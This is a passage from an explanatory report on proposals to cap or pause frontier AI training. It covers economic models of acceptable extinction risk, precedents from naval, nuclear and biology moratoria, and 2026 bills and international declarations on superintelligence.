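At γ = 2, an average American's well-being is 6 on a scale that ends at 7, so even infinite income can raise it by only a sixth. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would supply half of that gain anyway, which leaves an acceptable risk of 7.1 per cent. The benefit of a longer life is not limited by this ceiling, and people can weigh it directly against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

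Giving the future more weight can either raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. With infinite income and γ = 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. These results depend on treating a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

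The same method can justify large sacrifices for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. This could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year for two decades, if the spending works. The US gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. In most of the cases Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year even if future generations are given no weight. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, reports that the figure reaches 29.5 per cent if children and grandchildren are counted.

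### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone, x, satisfies

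(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Waiting makes sense if safety research lowers the risk faster than people die. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is a few years or none, because a long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the actual system to study, so the best policy is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. That is closer to Plan A, which pauses at the level of top experts, than to the MIRI draft, which would stop developers well before that level.

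The calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out everyone not yet born, although extinction would prevent their lives too. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the resulting case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's online discussion, a critic worries that people will quote its numbers as policy advice. Bostrom replies that they represent only one component of a more plausible view, not an all-things-considered one.

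### Whether delay makes the world safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development often does not increase the total danger, whereas Jones and Bostrom both assume that it can. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the annual risk depends on how advanced technology is. A stage with a 1 per cent annual risk that lasts 20 years carries a total risk of about 18 per cent, but getting through it in 10 years cuts that to about 9.5 per cent. If the world stayed at that stage permanently, catastrophe would eventually become certain.

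Richer societies may also buy more safety, so risk may first rise with development and then fall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites as possible evidence the growing share of spending on health and the sharp rise in alternative energy research. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

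This argument works better against stopping all technological progress than against capping frontier AI. The main result is about speeding up every technology together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it may be safer to hold back a dangerous technology while promoting protective ones. They also consider risk that comes from each new experiment, regardless of how long the world spends at each stage. Training the first superintelligence looks more like this kind of risk. Running such experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never running the most dangerous ones lowers it.

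The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, whereas AI companies compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such competition and finds that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk once it arrives. Limits on compute could therefore make AGI either safer or more dangerous.

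*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) argues that delaying the adoption of a new technology is valuable because society learns about its harms over time. If people adopt a technology everywhere before they understand it, they may be unable to reverse the damage, so adoption should start slowly and accelerate. According to the published version, if the harms are large and grow with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies will adopt it too fast if they don't bear all the harm they cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy in the model may be a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. Those measures control where people use AI, so the paper supports limits on deployment more directly than a cap on training.

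These models reach different conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about AI's benefits and the effects of extra time. Jones finds only low risks acceptable when AI mainly raises incomes and extra income quickly loses its value, while Bostrom finds high risks acceptable because he assumes AI would extend life by centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat time spent at a risky stage as dangerous, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman treat it as a source of information. None of these papers measures how much safer a pause would make AI.

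### A break-even calculation for a five-year delay

A delay gives up less than a permanent ban, so a smaller reduction in risk can justify it. Suppose a five-year delay costs everyone 5 per cent of consumption, or $2,000 a year on Jones's figures, after which incomes catch up. This is a far bigger loss than Furman's 0.6 per cent of GDP. With a life valued at $10 million, the delay pays for itself if it cuts the chance of extinction by

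5 × $2,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.1 percentage points

If incomes never caught up and stayed 5 per cent lower for 40 years, the answer would be 0.8 points.

The estimated cost of delay is much higher if AI also improves medicine. In Jones's example, AI halves the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Each year of delay then exposes everyone to an extra 0.5 per cent chance of dying, a loss valued at $50,000 per person. With other losses included, the total is $52,000 per person a year, and the delay must cut the chance of extinction by 2.6 percentage points to be worthwhile.

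The table shows how the answer changes with the discount rate and the weight given to future people. It assumes that any catastrophe would come ten years from now and that future people lose nothing from the delay.

| Annual loss per person | Discount rate | Only people alive now count | Future people count as much in total | Future people count ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (income) | 0% | 0.10 points | 0.05 | 0.01 |
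| $2,000 (income) | 3% | 0.13 points | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| $52,000 (income and medicine) | 0% | 2.6 points | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| $52,000 (income and medicine) | 3% | 3.3 points | 1.6 | 0.30 |

Discounting raises the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to justify restricting AI training, because people bear the losses now and avoid the catastrophe later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that with a high enough discount rate, immediate gains can outweigh an extinction that is certain to come eventually.

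Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. If the risk is that high, a delay that costs $52,000 a year would have to remove about a quarter of it to justify the cost. If the risk is 1 per cent, even eliminating it would not justify the cost unless future people were counted. The estimate of medical losses is probably too high, because it values every death at $10 million even though most people who die are old, and it assumes that a cap delays all the relevant medicine.

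Delay causes a much larger loss under Bostrom's assumptions. If people have 40 years of life left on average, about 12 per cent of those alive today would die during the five-year delay and miss the chance of another 1,400 years of life. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent today, the delay must cut it by 10.3 percentage points to be worthwhile, or by 7.7 points at a discount rate of 3 per cent. Discounting lowers the figure here because most of the loss lies centuries ahead. Without discounting, if the risk starts below 11.4 per cent, the delay is not worthwhile even if it removes the risk. But if future people count ten times as much as those alive now, cutting the original 20 per cent risk by 0.8 points is enough.

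### Political costs

These calculations leave out how a cap would affect the distribution of power. Whoever enforces the cap decides which projects go ahead and which get an exception. Bostrom warns that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could move the world towards totalitarianism. A pause that exempted national security would shift AI work from companies to armed forces, reducing democratic oversight and perhaps increasing the risk of a coup.

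Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk but expect a greater danger of authoritarianism without an agreement. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo argues that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons against domestic opponents, but superintelligence would be very effective in internal political struggles. A race could therefore concentrate power more than a cap would. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify compliance, which avoids a single world regulator. This arrangement protects countries from one another better than it protects citizens from their own government.

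Surveillance under the MIRI draft would at first affect mainly owners of large clusters and a few thousand researchers, but it would extend to many more people if governments had to lower the cap because algorithms improved.

A cap would also protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Under the MIRI draft, xAI could continue to sell access to Grok 4, while a newcomer could train a rival with at most one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The effect on countries is less clear. Scher and colleagues concede that the US would give up its technological lead, but American companies would keep the strongest existing models. Plan A might spread the advantage more widely, since publishing research and slowing the leaders would help others catch up.

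Poorer countries could lose most from waiting. Extra income is worth more to people who have little, so Jones expects them to accept more risk for higher living standards. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Under the MIRI draft, the US and China would decide how long everyone waits, and many of their citizens would lose less by waiting. Supporters of a cap can reply that extinction would kill the poor as well, and that poorer countries have no say in the present race either. Members could offer access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join. This would help people benefit from existing models, but would not replace treatments that only stronger models might discover.

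## Arms limits and research moratoria as precedents

Governments have set numerical limits on weapons for more than a century, and scientists have several times agreed to stop a line of research. The closest precedent for a compute cap is a 1974 treaty that banned nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The main weakness of such limits was already clear in the 1920s, when navies agreed to stop competing in battleships.

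### Warships by tonnage and gun calibre

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Britain and the US to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. None of these ships could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain, the US and Japan gave up 70 existing or planned ships between them. The treaty had no inspectors, so each navy relied on the others' declarations and on its own attachés and spies.

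Battleship construction nearly stopped for over a decade, but the competition moved to other ships. The treaty set no total for cruisers and only limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Every navy then built up to that limit. Aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons did not count toward any limit, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to weigh less. A conference in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, and Britain, the US and Japan agreed on totals only in 1930. Japan responded by building cruisers whose 6-inch guns could be replaced with 8-inch ones, and it replaced them in 1939, after the treaties had lapsed. Chips bought for inference could similarly be switched to training.

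Outright cheating did less damage. Some Italian cruisers exceeded 11,000 tons, and France began more battleships than the treaty allowed as Germany rearmed. The treaty ended because Japan would no longer accept its share. Japanese naval doctrine called for 70 per cent of American strength, and the treaty allowed only 60. Japan had signed partly because it expected to lose a building race and partly because Britain and the US promised not to fortify new Pacific bases. A fixed ratio of American to Chinese chips could cause similar resentment, though a concession elsewhere might make it acceptable for a time.

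### Launchers, warheads and a banned class of missile

The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet launchers (missile silos and submarine tubes). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that satellites were the only formally authorised way to check compliance, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The agreement didn't limit warheads, and both sides put more of them on each missile. An American Minuteman III carried three where the Minuteman II had carried one, and the largest Soviet missiles carried up to ten.

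START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The parties exchanged data on their forces, inspected declared sites, and used satellites to look for hidden ones. But the treaty assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile, and a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. Its successor, New START, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly.

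The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700. A complete ban is easier to check than a quota because a single missile is a violation. Baker notes that maintaining or improving the banned missiles would also have required flying them at banned ranges, which the other side could observe. The treaty still allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and China, which had not signed, built large numbers of ground-launched ones. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Verification had produced a warning but could not make Russia comply, and the US left the treaty in 2019 after five years of complaints.

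Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, US-Soviet arms limits and test bans. These systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems did fail. International inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon, which led governments to strengthen the inspections. An AI treaty that inspected only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

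### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty resembles a compute cap because it limited one measurable quantity, the energy of an explosion, to restrain weapons development. The US and the Soviet Union set the limit by bargaining. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that both had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads and had less need for very large tests. Soviet agencies wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four at 500 kilotons and so on. This scale would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, so the delegations left the threshold blank in the treaty for their leaders to fill in.

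Accounts of how the United States arrived at 150 kilotons conflict. Timerbaev repeats a former White House official's story that the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Henry Kissinger favoured 200, and President Nixon finally proposed 150. Graves, an American general involved in the negotiations, recalls in an oral history that the initial proposal was 50 kilotons and that it tripled after the weapons laboratories objected. Neither account describes anyone working out which yield would be dangerous. Graves also obtained an 18-month delay and extra money to complete high-yield tests before the limit applied. AI companies would have the same reason to hurry their largest training runs if governments announced a cap in advance.

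Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports that critics complained the estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test at the 150-kiloton limit could occasionally look like 300 kilotons. The rock under the main Soviet test site also carried the waves better than Nevada's, which made Soviet explosions seem larger. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported likely Soviet violations. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, but so did about as many American tests measured in the same way. Statistical studies found the Soviet results consistent with compliance.

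The negotiators had expected some of these disputes. According to FAS's history of the agreement, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two sides decided that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations but could lead to consultations. Even so, in 1976 Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, wrote to the White House about uncertainty over how to interpret the American position, while officials worked on tighter criteria. A compute cap would need similar rules, since a training run can use more FLOP than its developer planned.

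The treaty came into force only in December 1990, although both countries had said in 1976 that they would observe the limit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the breakthrough to joint experiments in which each country's experts assessed the other's methods of measuring yield. The final rules allowed on-site inspections of tests planned above 35 kilotons, less than a quarter of the limit. The MIRI draft likewise sets the threshold for monitoring training runs at a hundredth of its cap.

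Negotiators took three weeks to agree on the 150-kiloton limit for weapons tests, but about a year and a half to settle how to treat civilian explosions. The Soviet Union carried out 124 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as increasing gas production and creating underground storage. As Timerbaev explains, nobody could distinguish such an explosion from a weapons test, so a second treaty applied the same limit to each civilian explosion, including each one in a group. The MIRI draft likewise applies its cap to models with harmless uses, such as medical models.

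The limit stopped very large tests but not the development of new warheads. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) show in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* that American tests in the early 1980s clustered near the limit and between 5 and 15 kilotons, the range in which laboratories probably tested the first stage of larger weapons. They argue that a one-kiloton limit would have prevented new types of weapon above a few kilotons, because important parts of a warhead do not work at lower yields. They suggest allowing about one test a year at 5 to 15 kilotons to address worries about the reliability of old warheads.

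Their number had a basis in physics that a compute cap lacks, so negotiators choosing a cap would be more likely to settle on a figure convenient for both sides.

### Where the effort went

| Agreement | What it limited | How parties checked | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleship tonnage and guns | Declarations and intelligence | Cruisers and small carriers |
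| SALT I | Missile launchers | Satellites | More warheads per missile |
| START | Launchers and warheads | Data exchange, inspections and satellites | Bombs on aircraft, which the rules undercounted |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of one range | Inspections and flight monitoring | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and those of other countries |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Yield of each test | Seismology, later also inspections | New designs tested below the limit |

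All five agreements left a substitute legal, usually because the parties could not check it or did not want to give it up. Under a training cap, the obvious substitutes are better algorithms and data, post-training if the cap excludes it, and longer inference. Limits can still be useful when substitutes remain. The Washington treaty saved its members a great deal of money on battleships, and later agreements covered some of what earlier ones had missed. But it took eight years to limit cruiser tonnage, and START was signed 19 years after SALT I. If algorithms improve threefold a year, leaving them out of a cap for eight years would let effective compute grow about 6,600-fold.

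### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

By early November 1958 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause relied on public statements, with no treaty or inspectors. According to FAS, the talks failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the checks the other two considered necessary. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

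None of the three is known to have carried out a significant test in those years. However, von Hippel and colleagues report that the US ran experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a kilogram of TNT to study warhead safety. Pauses on AI training would raise a similar question about whether to allow small experiments that are harmless in themselves but useful for later development.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at roughly 50 megatons. A series of that size requires long preparation, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The US resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test. A moratorium on AI training could end the same way if one country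 had its data, code and chips ready and the others did not.

In 1963 the US, the UK and the Soviet Union agreed on a narrower ban that they could monitor from outside, covering nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They continued testing underground. The Soviet Union later stopped testing alone for 18 months from 1985, but the US kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. The pause brought some progress on verification, since the Soviet Union allowed a private American group to install seismic stations near its main test site.

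### Pauses in biology

Biologists have paused or discouraged several kinds of research, mostly without a treaty.

| Pause | Duration | What it covered | Compliance | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | Two types of experiment, worldwide but voluntary | No known breach | Agreement on safety rules at Asilomar |
| Gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | New US government funding for work on three groups of viruses | Enforced through grants, with exceptions | A new federal review process |
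| Heritable genome editing | Calls since 2018, with no global moratorium | Pregnancies from edited embryos | No births known by 2025 besides the three that prompted the calls | Still under debate |
| Mirror life | Call since December 2024 | Building mirror-image organisms | Nobody can build one yet | Open-ended |

Recombinant DNA work joins genes from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone experiments that might create bacteria resistant to antibiotics or carrying genes from tumour viruses. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for its grant holders in 1976, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not occur. The pause was short and affected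 a small field that depended on public money and had no products to sell.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dispute was over experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. In 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop some of this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government's 2014 pause did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories. It affected 21 projects, and NIH allowed ten of them to continue. Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH concluded that it did not cover an American organisation's work on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, a decision that critics later disputed. A review process replaced the pause, but the dispute continued, and an executive order in May 2025 again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

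Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018, 18 scientists from seven countries called for a moratorium, perhaps for five years, on its use in pregnancies but not in laboratory research. Governments never adopted a global moratorium, but many already banned such pregnancies, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Commercial interest has since grown, and by 2025 a start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could be made safe.

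Mirror life would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules that known organisms use. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and urged researchers not to create them unless strong evidence showed that they were safe. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells. Their appeal is the best precedent for stopping before a dangerous thing exists, but it has hardly been tested, because building a mirror cell would probably take at least another decade.

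### How AI training compares

| Activity | Number of actors | Commercial value | Visibility | Military value | Can outsiders tell safe from dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in 1958 | Three states | Very low | High for large tests | Very high | Rarely |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A small research field | Low at the time | Low | Some | Partly |
| Gain-of-function research | A small number of laboratories | Low | Low | Some | Often disputed |
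| Heritable genome editing | Potentially many clinics | Potentially high | Low before a birth | Low | Yes, if the limit is pregnancy |
| Mirror life | No one able to do it yet | Low | Low | Uncertain | Yes, if the limit is a living cell |
| Frontier AI training | A few companies and states | Extremely high | High for large sites, low for their use | High | Not reliably |

For a pause, AI's main advantage over biology is that it involves fewer actors, but this advantage would disappear if dangerous models became cheap to train. The clearest disadvantage is AI's commercial value, since none of the earlier pauses stopped an industry with more than a billion users and trillions of dollars in planned spending.

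AI training is also harder to observe than a nuclear test. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) cites an earlier finding that nobody could be confident of hiding an explosion above one or two kilotons from a complete monitoring network. Satellites may find a data centre, but a training run inside it produces no signal comparable to an explosion's.

The nuclear treaties show that states can agree to limit weapons of high military value. But the US and the Soviet Union kept enough warheads under those treaties to destroy each other, so a violation seldom threatened to be decisive. A state that stopped AI training could not be sure of keeping a comparable deterrent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of banning a weapon without inspections. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme despite the ban, and Finke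 notes that Boris Yeltsin later admitted to a violation.

Genome editing and mirror life have the clearest boundaries, because a pregnancy or a living cell is easy to define. An AI developer may not know whether a model is restricted until after training it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes one study of the INF Treaty which concludes that making permitted and restricted AI systems technically distinguishable would be crucial for verification. A FLOP threshold is a crude way to distinguish them.

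### Whether the comparisons mislead

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. States developed nuclear weapons for a narrow military use, while AI is useful across the economy and mostly comes from private companies. Software is easy to copy, and AI changes faster than treaties do. Governments also lack a shared experience like the bombing of Hiroshima to convince them of the danger.

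Hatz replies that the differences can be informative. In 1946, for example, the US proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could make the same objection to a cap that left American companies with the strongest models. The reply is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that any particular nuclear arrangement would work for AI.

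Baker's case is narrower, covering only AI training on large numbers of specialised chips. States have already accepted many of the intrusions that verification would require. Nearly all have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the US and the Soviet Union even shared those of their nuclear weapon bases. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as existing nuclear inspections or less. The International Atomic Energy Agency spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Governments would first need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Baker advises them to start with a modest verification system and expand it, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

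This answers the objection that software is impossible to inspect, if the methods for checking chips work and large training runs still need many chips, but it does not answer the objection about commercial value. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also relies mainly on nuclear precedents, because they provide the longest record of hostile superpowers developing ways to verify each other's promises. That is a good reason to use them for military AI, the paper's subject, but a weaker one for a cap that would mainly restrict companies.

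Another objection is that nuclear treaties mostly limited weapons that already existed, while an AI treaty would forbid something new. The best counterexample is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted 30 years. Finke points out that it restricted future as well as existing missile defences, so each side gave up a possible military advantage. But both sides had reason to think missile defences would only provoke the other into building more missiles, whereas many governments and companies still expect to gain from more powerful AI.

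The success of the biological pauses is also hard to judge. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop and agree on rules, but it doesn't show that their pause prevented a disaster, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than many scientists had feared.

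## Who supports limits and who opposes them

Most people who want limits on AI do not run AI labs, so they have to persuade companies and governments. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974, by contrast, were asking their own colleagues to stop. Since 2023, the main request from supporters of AI limits has grown from a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

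In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory paused and no government intervened. Musk founded xAI the same year, which later carried out the largest known training run.

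Two months later Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing was easy because the statement included no call for limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes similar promises from 2025, in which Meta would "stop development" and OpenAI would "halt further development" if their safeguards fell short.

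FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. In treaty terms, this is a moratorium with no time limit and two conditions for lifting it, but no one is responsible for deciding when the conditions are met. More than 100,000 people signed, including deep-learning pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. No government adopted the prohibition, though it soon had a sponsor in the US Senate.

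Some company leaders expressed conditional support for a slowdown in 2026. In January, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, and in February, Amodei favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for tools that could slow development. By September, Altman, Amodei and Musk were all calling for more government oversight, which put them at odds with President Trump, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One expert thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

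### Bills in the US Congress

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet-level department wrote safety rules. Companies that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

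The scope of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* depends on its definitions. According to the sponsors' summary, a system counts as superintelligence if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. That is a much lower bar than beating the best humans at essentially everything. Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. On a literal reading, the ban could already cover Astra, in which case the new department would have to supervise its destruction.

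The summary gives no compute figure for the "advanced" development that would pause, so a company could not tell from it which training runs had to stop. The pause ends when the department's rules are in place. After that, a run of any size might be legal if its developer could satisfy the regulator.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Still, opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, and Sanders had appeared at a conference with Bannon a week earlier. Other Democrats with presidential ambitions have preferred oversight to a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom, for instance, signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

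Earlier in 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a different kind of halt, a bill that would forbid anyone to build or upgrade AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the lawmakers wanted to buy time for strong federal rules. The bill's findings (U.S. Congress) also cite Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots, so fear of job losses is part of the case for the bill. The moratorium would limit future hardware but would not stop training, so a company that already had 100,000 GPUs at one site could keep using them for frontier runs.

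Most other federal proposals regulate models without stopping their development. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on the day Sanders announced the ban, would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would set up a federal testing programme and require officials to study ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. They would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days.

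Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals, all of which would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the closest of the three to a cap. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but it sets no fixed ceiling on FLOP. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, it would grow about 350-fold in that time.

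### Heads of government in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway led the launch of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators, and wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds.

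That last request resembles the trigger in a conditional halt, but crossing the threshold would lead only to a meeting. The leaders did not ask for a compute limit or commit anyone to stopping. The first signatories included the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not the US, China, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which hold most of the chips or the means of making them.

On 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre, who heads FLI, welcomed the appeals made at the UN that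 week but wanted every country to license developers and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). FLI's policy director made a similar demand a few days later in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), Andrea Miotti, whose 2023 treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

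Six of the governments that had been discussing these ideas, including France and Canada, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and other companies. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing findings that are not sensitive, and to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Having comparable tests could eventually make a cap easier to run, but the standards restrict training only if an authority includes that restriction in them.

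The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most recent proposal on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office describes a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he wants nations to agree that people must always keep control. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It would not limit compute or halt training, although a strict rule on human oversight might rule out some automated AI research. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, so the compact may delay binding rules at home.

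### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

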